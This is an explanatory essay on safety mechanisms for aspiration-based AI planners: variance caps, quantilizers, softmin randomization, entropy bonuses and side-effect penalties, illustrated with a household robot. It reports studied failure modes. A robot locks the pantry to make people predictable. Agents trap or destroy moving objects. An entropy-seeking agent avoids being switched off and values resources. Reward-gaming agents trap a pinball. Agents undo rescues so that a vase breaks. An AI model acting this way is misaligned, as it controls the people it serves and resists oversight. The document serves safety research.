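Low-variance plans are also inconsistent over time, meaning that the best plan at the start may no longer be the best one later. In the earlier example, the neighbor brings either no apples or two. At the start, the best plan is to buy two apples if the neighbor brings none and none if the neighbor brings two, so that the household always has two. Once the neighbor has left, however, buying any fixed number of apples adds no further variance. Dima and colleagues' formula measures only the variance still to come at each step, so a robot that considers only this variance has no reason to adjust its purchase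 to what the neighbor brought.

A robot that does keep to the original plan can also behave strangely. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that someone with unexpectedly large early gains may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small. For example, if a merchant gave the robot a crate of free apples, it might throw them away.

### Locking the pantry

The people around a robot also make its results unpredictable. Suppose the household wants an average of 14 apples left at the end of the day, and one member eats either none or four, with equal probability. The robot can buy 16 apples, which leaves 16 or 12, or it can buy 14 and lock the pantry, which leaves exactly 14. Both plans fulfill the aspiration, but the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of zero, so a planner that strictly minimizes variance locks the pantry.

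The robot could do this even with a correct model and a well-chosen target. The criterion also doesn't distinguish between harmless and harmful ways of making the result predictable. If the robot could ask the person in the morning how many apples they were going to eat, it could buy 14 or 18 accordingly, which would also achieve zero variance and get the same score as locking. The quicker estimate gives the robot no reason to prefer the lock, because both of the original plans aim for 14 apples. The robot has a reason to prefer it only when the planner calculates the variance correctly.

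The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might go on using resources to count and inspect them. Bostrom's agent tries to remove its doubt about something that has already happened, while the pantry robot changes what will happen. In both cases, a modest target leads to unlimited effort because the agent keeps pursuing certainty about it. A planner of the kind Dima and colleagues study always knows the current state of its world, so it has no reason to recount, but a robot with imperfect sensors could have both problems.

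Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal definition that fits the pantry. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision D and its utility U. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, the expected utility would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while D influenced everything else as before:

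E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

In the pantry example, let the utility be minus the squared distance of the remaining stock from 14, and let X be the number of apples eaten. The optimal decision is to buy 14 apples and lock the pantry, which gives a utility of 0. If the robot still bought 14 apples but people ate what they would have eaten with the pantry open, the household would have 14 or 10 apples left, and the expected utility would fall to −8. The robot therefore has a control incentive on X.

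Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Here the chain runs from the lock to the apples eaten, then to the stock, then to the utility. If the metric were the number of apples bought, the chain would be broken and the robot would gain nothing from the lock. But the household would then have no control over how many apples it has left.

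Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. It has an incentive to influence its users' opinions, for instance because the clicks of more emotional users may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of each user's original preferences, so that changing a user's opinions no longer raises the reward.

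The pantry robot could likewise calculate variance from a fixed forecast of what people would eat if the robot left them alone. Under that forecast, buying 16 apples has a variance of 4, and so does buying 14 and locking them up. The fix works only if the forecast covers everything that the robot could make more predictable. A robot with a fixed forecast of appetites but not of visitors might still turn the neighbor away. The designer therefore faces the same difficulty as a user who tries to list every hazard in the aspiration set.

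The diagrams show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes control incentives from intentions. A control incentive depends on whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, while an intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. We need experiments to find out whether agents act on an incentive to make the world predictable.

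### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was to avoid surprise. During each episode, the agent fits a probability distribution p to the states it has visited so far. Its reward for reaching a new state s is

r = log p(s),

so familiar states earn more than unusual ones. If p is a normal distribution, the reward falls with the squared distance from the average state, which makes the signal a close relative of variance.

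The researchers chose environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, falling pieces gradually fill the board. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. In other environments, a simulated humanoid slides toward a cliff, stands on a moving treadmill, or has to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

The agents learned to keep their surroundings in order without any reward for the task. In Tetris they played almost perfectly by the end of training, about as well as agents trained on the game's own reward. They dodged fireballs in Doom, and the humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff. The estimated entropy of the states they visited, a measure of how varied and unpredictable those states are, was lower than under random play by 43.1 and 7.3 in the two Doom scenarios and by 11.9 in Tetris. For agents rewarded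 for seeking novelty, entropy stayed within 1.5 of random play.

In another test, enemies chased the agent through a house that had a safe room behind doors whose positions changed every episode. With an added bonus for exploration, the agent learned to search for the doors. This exposed it to more surprise early in the episode, but much less later. An agent rewarded for predictability can therefore accept some disorder at first to reach a more orderly situation.

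Most of this behavior is harmless or useful. Berseth and colleagues suggest that avoiding surprise might also reduce the damage from a badly specified reward, by discouraging unusual behavior. They also tried it as a secondary reward, adding a multiple of it to the reward for a task. This helped a humanoid learn to walk sooner and fall less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the same idea to simulated energy pricing. The best weight on the surprise term was about 0.12, and the term made energy use steadier.

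An agent that avoids surprise but sees only part of its world can stay where little changes and ignore the rest instead of controlling it. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture) to prevent this. An IC2 agent models the whole environment, including objects out of view, and its reward encourages it to keep the modeled state from varying. If it loses sight of a moving object, it can reduce its uncertainty by finding the object, then keep that uncertainty low by stopping the object.

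The researchers tested the method in three environments:

- In a grid of 15 by 15 cells, five particles move around one of two rooms. The agent sees only an area of five by five cells and can permanently stop particles in view.
- In a large 3D room, the agent can freeze a bouncing box or block its path.
- In a Doom arena, monsters approach an agent that cannot move but can turn and shoot.

They trained each kind of agent three times and ran each of the resulting policies for 50 episodes. None of the agents received a reward for catching or killing anything. Their typical behavior depended on the form of predictability or information that the researchers rewarded:

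| Rewarded | Typical behavior |
|---|---|
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | Hid from moving objects |
| New information about the state of the world | Found moving objects and watched them without interfering |
| A stable state of the world, including what is out of view (IC2) | Found moving objects and stopped or shot them |

In the Doom arena, the agents rewarded for information turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view, while the IC2 agents kept turning and shot the monsters. In the room with the box, IC2 agents tended to freeze it, while agents with a related reward trapped it against a wall. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with such a reward might try to trap or disable one another. They also warn that an agent without safeguards "may learn to trap or destroy" living things around it, unless it expects cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

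A planner that minimizes the variance of the household's stock resembles the IC2 agents more than the agents that hide. The stock changes whether or not the robot is watching, so looking away doesn't make it more predictable. But the incentive is narrower than IC2's because the variance covers only the user's metrics. The robot would have no reason to stop a bouncing ball that never affects the number of apples. The experimental agents also maximized their reward, had no aspiration set to meet, and acted in simple worlds where stopping things was one of the few things they could do. The experiments show that such an incentive can lead agents to control their environment without being told to, but not how often an aspiration-based planner would act on it.

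### Weaker versions of the criterion

Counting only the variance that comes from the planner's own randomizing removes the incentive to lock the pantry. Buying 16 apples then scores zero, the same as locking the pantry, because the robot doesn't randomize in either case. But this version ignores risks that the planner chooses to take. Suppose the target for the apple trip is four apples. The robot can walk and buy a second pack with probability 1/3, which yields three or six apples. It can also take the bus and always buy two packs, which yields six apples with probability 2/3 and otherwise none. The walking policy has a variance of 2, all from the robot's own randomizing. The bus policy has a variance of 8, but none of it counts because it all comes from the bus service, so the robot takes the bus even though the outcome is less predictable.

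The SatisfIA researchers prefer to keep the full variance as a criterion, but they advise against strictly minimizing it or any other criterion. They recommend a softmin choice, which makes actions with a lower loss more likely but not certain. If the loss is the variance multiplied by a weight β, the robot is e^(4β) times as likely to lock the pantry as to buy 16 apples. It locks the pantry 73% of the time with β = 0.25 and 55% of the time with β = 0.05. Even with β = 0, it does so 50% of the time, because there are only two plans to choose from.

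Lowering β also weakens the protection against lotteries. If the planner chose in the same way among the policies that average 2.5 apples, the coin toss between six apples and none would be 15% as likely as the most predictable policy with β = 0.25, and 69% as likely with β = 0.05. With a soft criterion, the planner pursues predictability less strongly but still treats the lock as an advantage.

A cap on the variance is more promising. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* mentions a goal that requires an average stock of 26 apples with a standard deviation of at most 3, which means a variance of at most 9. If the household with the unpredictable eater set the same cap, the robot could buy 16 apples, leave the pantry open and stay well within the cap. The cap would also allow some randomizing. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that under such a cap, a randomized policy can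 sometimes reach a higher average than any deterministic one.

The user has to write the cap in a form that the planner can handle. A limit on the variance itself is not a convex condition if the mean may vary. For example, being certain of 12 apples and being certain of 16 both have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 4. The user can instead limit the average squared distance from a fixed number c:

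E[(τ − c)²] = Var(τ) + (Eτ − c)².

This quantity is never smaller than the variance, so a limit on it also limits the variance. It is an ordinary expected value, so the user can add it to the aspiration set as another metric, as long as the planner's states include the running total.

If the household capped the variance at only 2, the robot would have to lock the pantry at least half the time, because leaving it open always produces a variance of at least 4. A cap of zero would require the lock every day. Setting the cap at the lowest achievable variance is the same as strict minimization, so the user needs to know roughly how much the household's appetite normally varies. A generous cap removes the reason to lock the pantry, but the planner could still lock it. To make the robot prefer an open pantry, the designer would need to add a criterion that penalizes locking it, such as a measure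 of disruption.

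## Choosing at random among acceptable actions

A planner that strictly applies a single criterion, as the pantry-locking robot does with variance, always picks the plan that scores best on it, whatever else that plan does. Choosing at random among acceptable actions avoids this. Dima and colleagues consider random choice a useful safety measure in itself, since "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

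Suppose the household's robot has 100 acceptable routes to the market, one of which crosses the neighbor's flowerbeds. If it picks a route at random, it tramples the flowers on 1% of trips. If it always takes the shortest route, and that route crosses the flowerbeds, it tramples them every time. Random choice is therefore useful for limiting hazards that nobody thought to list. It adds little for hazards that the user can name, because a cap in the aspiration set controls those directly. It also makes results less predictable, which conflicts with the preference for low variance.

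### The quantilizer bound

Taylor's quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction q of a base distribution D, comes with a proof of how much harm a random choice can do. The probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability. For every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

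Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the ranking leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ_a Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a D(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of q = 0.1, where the expected harm is at most ten times the base distribution's. If people cross the flowerbeds on 1% of trips, this quantilizer does so on at most 10%. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

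Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument. Suppose a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the base distribution does. If all the hidden harm comes from that action, the expected harm is t times as high. An action that the base distribution never includes could do unlimited harm without affecting the average harm under that distribution. The forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that this undermines a common compromise, in which an agent maximizes a score minus a penalty for unusual actions. Such an agent still tends to settle on one action, and when there is a continuum of actions, the base distribution gives any single action a probability of zero.

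The assumption that hidden harm is never negative matters. Carey divides an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Suppose the implicit reward averages at least −k under the base distribution and never exceeds c for any action. The quantilizer's average implicit reward is then at least

−(k + (1 − q)·c)/q.

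With q = 0.1 and k = 1, this worst case is −10 if c = 0 and −19 if c = 1. The guarantee weakens because unexpectedly good actions in the base distribution can offset harmful ones, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful ones. If neither the unexpected benefits nor the harm has a limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards, using recordings of human play as the base distribution:

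| Environment | Flawed reward | What a reward-maximizing agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper, a simulated walking task | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score, without a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring |

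The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers on the true measure in all three environments. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Most of the safety in these tests therefore came from staying close to human behavior. The results don't match the theory well, because the theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where imitation did better. One reason may be that the agents learned from a limited number of recordings and could only approximate the distribution that the theorem assumes.

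### Softmin choice and its temperature

A softmin choice, unlike a quantilizer, has no sharp cutoff. If L(a) is the loss that the secondary criteria assign to action a, the planner draws a candidate with probability

p(a) = exp(−β·L(a)) / Σ_b exp(−β·L(b)).

1/β is called the temperature, by analogy with physics. At a very high temperature the draw is almost uniform, and at a very low one the planner almost always takes the action with the lowest loss.

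A designer may not know what temperature is suitable, since it depends on the units of the loss. The SatisfIA researchers suggest setting it automatically:

β = η / (L_max − L_min),

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest losses among the available actions, and η is a fixed positive number. The action with the lowest loss is then exp(β·(L_max − L_min)) = e^η times as likely as the one with the highest. With η = 3, the odds are about 20 to 1.

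A bound like Taylor's follows. Suppose there are n actions. The numerator of p(a) is at most exp(−β·L_min), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(−β·L_max). Dividing one by the other gives

p(a) ≤ e^η / n.

Uniform choice would give each of the n actions a probability of 1/n, so no action is more than e^η times as likely as it would be under uniform choice. Expected harm is therefore at most e^η times that of uniform choice, just as a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. For this bound, η = 3 corresponds to a q of about 5%.

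The automatic rule has a drawback because it uses only the range of losses. If the robot has two plans and locking the pantry has the lower variance, the robot locks it 95% of the time at η = 3, however small the difference in variance. Conversely, one option with a very large loss can make the others almost equally likely. With losses of 0, 1 and 1,000, the first action is only 0.3% more likely than the second. If the designer removes the third action, the first becomes 20 times as likely as the second.

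### A worst-case calculation

The bound shows how much protection remains when the criterion is wrong. Suppose that 1% of the available actions are harmful, and that the criterion gives all of them the lowest loss and all other actions the highest. The chance of a harmful action in one step is then

0.01·e^η / (0.01·e^η + 0.99),

or about 17% for η = 3. If the same thing happens at each of ten steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Uniform choice gives about 10%.

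These figures are a worst case. To reach them, a criterion would have to favor exactly the harmful actions at every step, and designers choose criteria they expect to do the opposite. But a systematic flaw could come close to the worst case, since a criterion that favors locking the pantry today will probably favor it tomorrow.

A lower η reduces both the damage a bad criterion can do and the benefit of a good one. With η = 1, the worst case is 2.7% per step and 24% over ten steps. A designer could also divide a fixed allowance of 3 equally among the ten steps, so that η = 0.3 at each. The worst case over the episode is then about 13%, not much more than under uniform choice.

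Choosing at random at each step protects strongly against harm that requires many specific actions, but a modest bias toward those actions removes most of the protection. Suppose a harmful plan requires one particular action out of ten at each of ten steps. Under uniform choice, the probability of completing it is one in ten billion. If the criterion gives each required action the lowest loss and the others the highest, softmin choice with η = 3 selects the required action 69% of the time at each step and completes the plan in about 2.5% of episodes. The bound for a whole sequence is the product of the bounds for its steps, here e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Quantilizers that act step by step have the same problem, and MIRI reports that Taylor found them to behave poorly in repeated games.

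### Whether harmful actions are rare

Some members of the SatisfIA team expect randomization to increase safety, but Heitzig doubts that uniform choice is enough. In an online discussion of the project, Heitzig argued that unsafe ways to fulfill a goal might be too common for a random choice to avoid them reliably. On this view, the planner should use explicit safety criteria to select plans and add randomness to avoid pursuing those criteria too far.

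The next table shows how the chance of at least one harmful action in ten steps depends on the share of harmful actions, with η = 3 for the softmin choices. A good criterion here gives all harmful actions the highest loss and all others the lowest, and a bad one does the reverse.

| Share of harmful actions | Uniform choice | Softmin, good criterion | Softmin, bad criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 84% |
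| 10% | 65% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | Almost 100% |

Uniform choice is fairly safe when harmful actions are very rare, and using a criterion then adds a risk of its own. If harmful actions are common, uniform choice is useless over a long episode and the planner needs an effective criterion. Even a good criterion then fails too often at this temperature, so the designer would also have to filter out the worst actions before sampling.

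When a planner chooses at random among acceptable actions, the risk depends on the share of those actions that are harmful, which can be much higher than the share among all actions. For example, 10 of 1,000 possible actions might be harmful, or 1%. But if the goal is demanding and only 20 of the 1,000 can help to meet it, those 20 might include all 10 harmful ones, making the share 50%. A quantilizer fails in the same way if the only actions near the top of its ranking are harmful.

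The share also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If a robot's program treats every steering angle as a separate action, most random choices on a mountain road are dangerous. A quantilizer partly avoids this problem by using human behavior as its base distribution, which makes bizarre plans rare, such as delegating the task to a maximizer (MIRI's example). Softmin choice can also use such a distribution, D. Multiplying exp(−β·L(a)) by D(a) before normalizing ensures that no action is more than e^η times as likely as under D. This resembles the separate criterion of staying close to a default policy.

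The bound covers the draw of a candidate, not the action the planner finally takes. In the apple trip with a target of 2.5 apples, suppose the robot draws its free candidate uniformly from walking, taking the bus and staying at home, then draws any counterweight uniformly from the eligible actions. The robot takes the bus whenever either draw selects it, so it takes the bus 67% of the time, walks 28% and stays at home 6%. If the target leaves only one possible action, the temperature makes no difference.

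### Robustness of agents trained to act randomly

Experiments with learning agents provide some evidence on what random behavior protects against. In maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[Σ_t (r_t + α·H_t)].

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and H_t is the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ_a p(a)·log p(a). With n actions, entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and log n, its maximum, if it chooses uniformly. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is a softmin choice with the negative reward as its loss and α as its temperature.

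Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that optimizing the maximum entropy objective is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who changes the reward within certain limits. They prove a related guarantee for changes in how the environment responds to actions, but it requires training the agent on a more pessimistic reward that includes a term for how random the environment is. The range of changes covered grows with the policy's entropy.

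In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then placed an obstacle in the way. An agent trained on reward alone always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum entropy agent had learned many routes and often got around it. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst direction to move the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only the maximum entropy agent succeeded almost every time after shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither did after larger ones.

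The agents adjusted how randomly they acted instead of just adding noise to a fixed plan. In a navigation task, the maximum entropy agent acted precisely near penalized areas and more randomly once it had passed them. Robustness required a large entropy weight, however. When the researchers pushed the puck aside mid-episode, only the agent with the largest weight coped with the bigger disturbances.

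These results concern changes that make the usual way of doing a task fail. A household robot that knows many routes is better prepared for one being closed, but it will also sometimes cross the flowerbeds. If trampling flowers doesn't reduce the reward, an agent can trample them and still be perfectly robust to such changes.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, examine which errors in the reward the guarantee covers. They find that in the earlier analysis, which used a plain entropy bonus, the imagined adversary can only increase the reward, so the guarantee does not cover actions that are worse than the agent believes. They correct this by measuring how far the policy π departs from a reference policy π₀, such as uniform choice, instead of entropy alone. With a uniform reference, the agent behaves the same way, but the guarantee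 is more useful.

Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the agent overestimates the reward of action a, with a negative value for an underestimate. The guarantee covers every pattern of errors for which, in each state,

Σ_a π₀(a)·exp(β·Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

For all such patterns, the policy's true average reward is at least its believed average reward minus 1/β times its divergence from the reference.

The condition is strict about hidden harm. Suppose there are 100 actions, the reference is uniform, the reward is measured in euros, and β = 1. If one action is €3 worse than the agent believes, the condition holds only if the other actions are on average better than it believes, by at least about €0.21 each if they all differ by the same amount. If one action is more than €4.61 worse, 0.01·exp(Δ) alone exceeds 1, so the condition fails however much better the other actions are. With β = 10, which makes the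 policy less random, this limit falls to €0.46.

The guarantee therefore covers moderate errors that are partly offset by errors in the other direction, but not a rare catastrophe that the reward leaves out. The bound of e^η is more useful for such a catastrophe because it holds for harm of any size, but it only limits the harm relative to uniform choice. If uniform choice has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a cap of 20 times that still allows a 20% chance.

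### When an entropy bonus misleads

In tasks that require precision, an entropy bonus can lead an agent to prefer failure. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two states and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other number earns a reward of −20. In the bad state, every number earns a reward of −1.

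An agent that maximizes only reward goes to the good state and picks a number close to zero. Now suppose entropy is also rewarded, with a weight of 1. In the good state the agent must stay within an interval of length 0.2, which has an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61 (entropy can be negative when the options form a continuum), so the total value is about 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state the agent loses whatever number it picks, so it can choose freely from an interval of length 2, and the total is about −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The agent therefore prefers the bad state.

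Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard maximum entropy algorithm, on this problem, and it settled on the bad state. PPO, their non-maximum-entropy comparison, learned the correct choice. They also prove that one could add such traps to any decision problem with continuous actions, misleading the maximum entropy agent as much as desired without changing which policy is optimal. More training would not help, because the trap changes the policy the algorithm converges to.

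The effect also appeared in a more realistic task, flying a simulated quadrotor along a path. Soft actor-critic learned to do this with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics, where PPO could succeed. In such a task, only a narrow range of actions avoids a mistake, and recovering from one may be impossible. Eysenbach and Levine's puck, by contrast, can reach its goal by many routes.

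An entropy bonus can still favor safety if the penalty for failure is large enough. Near a cliff, only some moves are safe, so an agent rewarded for acting randomly has a reason to stay away from the edge. In Zhang and colleagues' example, raising the penalty for the bad state from 1 to anything above about 1.3 would reverse the agent's preference. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies entropy bonuses as a route to robust safety. In one experiment, the researchers vary the penalty for failure and the entropy weight in a grid world with a cliff. They also train agents to control a pendulum and a hopping robot at ten entropy weights from 0.1 to 1.0, and test them under disturbances. A designer who relies on this effect has to identify the failures and penalize them enough, which is impossible for hazards that nobody foresaw.

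### Entropy as a goal

A planner that draws its next action at random has no reason to care how many choices it will have later. An agent that earns a bonus for future entropy does. The difference is easy to calculate with a formula from Dima and colleagues for the policy that makes the future as random as possible. In a world where actions have certain results, the greatest entropy available from state s is

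H(s) = log Σ_a exp(H(s_a)),

where s_a is the state that follows action a, and H is zero at the end of the episode. Working backward, exp(H(s)) is simply the number of different sequences of actions that the agent could still carry out. The entropy-maximizing policy takes each action with a probability proportional to the number of sequences that remain open after it.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it has ten possible actions at each of three further steps, which makes 1,000 possible sequences, compared with only one if it switches off. A planner that chooses uniformly at each step switches off half the time. The entropy-maximizing agent switches off once in 1,001 times. With ten further steps instead of three, it would switch off about once in ten billion times.

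This agent avoids the switch because being off leaves it nothing to choose from, even though it gets no reward for staying on. It would also value keys, money and tools because they give it more options. If an agent's objective combines reward with entropy, and entropy has weight α, staying on for the three steps adds α·log 1,000, or about 6.9α. The agent therefore favors staying on unless switching off brings at least that much more reward. Some theorems predict a similar tendency toward power in maximizers, but here the cause is an entropy bonus that designers often add for robustness.

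The SatisfIA researchers' leading hypothesis rules out maximizing any function of the state of the world, but they say they might allow some constrained maximization of entropy, because entropy is a property of the policy. The example with the switch shows that this exception needs a limit. Entropy in the current choice depends only on the policy, but an agent that maximizes entropy over the whole future values each state by the options it offers. A softmin choice avoids the resulting incentive to seek states with more options if its loss has no term for future entropy. Dima and colleagues instead calculate the maximum future entropy to measure how much disorder an agent could cause, and propose that the planner prefer actions that keep it low.

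## Preferring actions that disturb little

Favoring low variance or choosing at random does not discourage the robot from locking the pantry or damaging the flowerbeds. Researchers have proposed general measures of disruption that they hope will cover hazards nobody thought to list. An aspiration-based planner can use such a measure as a loss, so that it tends to pick the less disruptive of the actions that meet its goal.

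### How much the agent could do

Dima and colleagues call the greatest entropy that an agent could cause from a given state the *disordering potential*. They want to keep the agent out of positions from which it could throw its surroundings into disorder, either through a malfunction or on purpose. The formula in the previous section covers actions with certain results. When results are uncertain, the term H(s_a) in that formula becomes

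H(s, a) = E[−log T(s′|s, a) + H(s′)],

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of the next state.

If an agent has k distinguishable options at each of n steps, and the result of every option is certain, there are kⁿ possible sequences and the disordering potential is n·log k. Over three steps, the potential is 2.08 with two options per step and 6.91 with ten. The earlier robot has ten options at each of three steps, and it almost never switches itself off if it maximizes entropy. If it instead makes a softmin choice with the disordering potential as its loss and β = 1, it stays on only once in 1,001 times. If the robot still has apples to buy, the aspiration set limits how often it can switch off.

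The measure counts possibilities, whether or not they are harmful. A robot that chooses among ten colors of wrapping paper for each of three parcels has a disordering potential of 6.91, while a robot whose only option is to burn down the house has a potential of zero. Destruction can lower the loss, because a robot has fewer options once the market has burned down. The measure also counts random events in the surroundings. A neighbor who is equally likely to visit or stay away adds log 2, or 0.69, so the robot has a reason to turn the neighbor away.

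The calculated value also depends on how the designer lists the actions. The definition concerns the sequence of states, but the formula also counts the choice of action. If the robot can pay with either hand, that choice can increase the result by as much as 0.69, even though both actions lead to the same state.

The SatisfIA project's *webppl-agents-satisfia*, a code library for simulating aspiration-based agents, includes a measure of power that is easier to compute. It is the squared width of the range of achievable Totals, (V_max − V_min)². In the apple trip, this is 9 after the robot sets out on foot, 4 after it boards the bus and 0 if it stays at home. The bus gets a lower value than walking partly because it sometimes fails to arrive, which has little to do with power. The measure also covers only the user's metrics, so it would not change if the robot obtained a master key to every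 house on the street, because the robot could still buy the same number of apples.

### How much the agent has changed

A different approach is to measure the change itself. The SatisfIA team suggests the expected distance between the final state and the initial one,

E[d(s_end, s_0)],

for some distance d that the designer chooses. Temporary changes cost nothing, so the robot may open a gate if it closes it again.

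In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) treat low impact as a separate objective. At each step, the agent receives a signal for the change in a measure of the state, such as whether a door is open. These changes add up to the difference between the final and initial values, so closing a door cancels the negative signal from opening it. One of their action rules sets a threshold on impact instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. The agent first tries to keep its impact within the threshold, and then maximizes its performance on the task.

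Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, ran this agent again on four small grid tasks. In the first, the agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by taking another route. In the second, it can push a box out of the way, either irreversibly into a corner or by a longer, reversible route. The other two tasks involve carrying bottles that the agent may drop. The researchers scored each agent with a measure that it could not observe, which included penalties for lasting damage. The table gives average scores during 5,000 episodes of learning:

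| Task | Threshold on impact | Equally weighted sum of performance and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Box | 10.76 | −14.97 |
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 28.76 |

The threshold made a large difference in the door and box tasks and little in the other two. By the end of training, the agent with the threshold behaved optimally in all four. But the threshold has to suit the scale of the impact signal. When Smith and colleagues divided that signal by ten without adjusting the threshold, the agent's average score fell to −0.63 in the door task and −14.95 in the box task, about the same as the weighted-sum agent's scores.

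Thresholds also sometimes led the agents to stop doing anything useful during training, because the risk of exceeding the threshold was too high. Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy estimates interfere with this kind of rule. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods of this type have no theoretical guarantees and can fail to reach the goal.

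A user of an aspiration-based planner could get a similar threshold by adding impact to the metrics and capping its expected value. The planner would calculate impact from its model, which avoids the noise of learning. It could also check before starting whether the cap is achievable, and it wouldn't maximize performance once it had met the cap.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Measuring distance from the starting state has a serious flaw when the world changes on its own. If the household eats apples during the day, the pantry differs more from how it was that morning, so a robot that minimizes this distance has another reason to lock the pantry.

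Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that a designer has to make: a baseline state s′ to compare the current state with, and a measure of deviation d. In their setup, an agent maximizes its task reward minus β·d(s; s′). They compare three baselines:

- the starting state;
- the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start;
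- the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing in the last step only, which they call *stepwise inaction*.

They tested these in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to its goal. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. These were the typical results with penalties that compare what the agent can still reach or attain:

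| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the sushi off the belt | Saved the vase |
| No action since the start | Left the sushi alone | Took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back to break |
| No action in the last step | Left the sushi alone | Saved the vase |

Putting the vase back on the belt is called *offsetting*. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty until the agent undoes the rescue. Some variants that penalized only irreversible losses avoided offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

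An aspiration-based planner could also offset, by putting the vase back on the belt, if its metric recorded only that it had taken the vase off. If the metric recorded whether the vase was intact at the end of the episode, putting it back would violate the goal. The user can therefore protect an intended result by measuring it at the end, but this doesn't protect useful side effects that no metric covers.

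Stepwise inaction has a different weakness, in that it can miss delayed effects. A vase is still intact right after the agent places it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, one with its last action and one without it.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. When a car is on a winding road, for example, inaction at any moment leads to a crash, so a planner judged against inaction gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

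### Keeping states within reach

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure of deviation is *relative reachability*. They first define how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π needs and γ is at most 1. If γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

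d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

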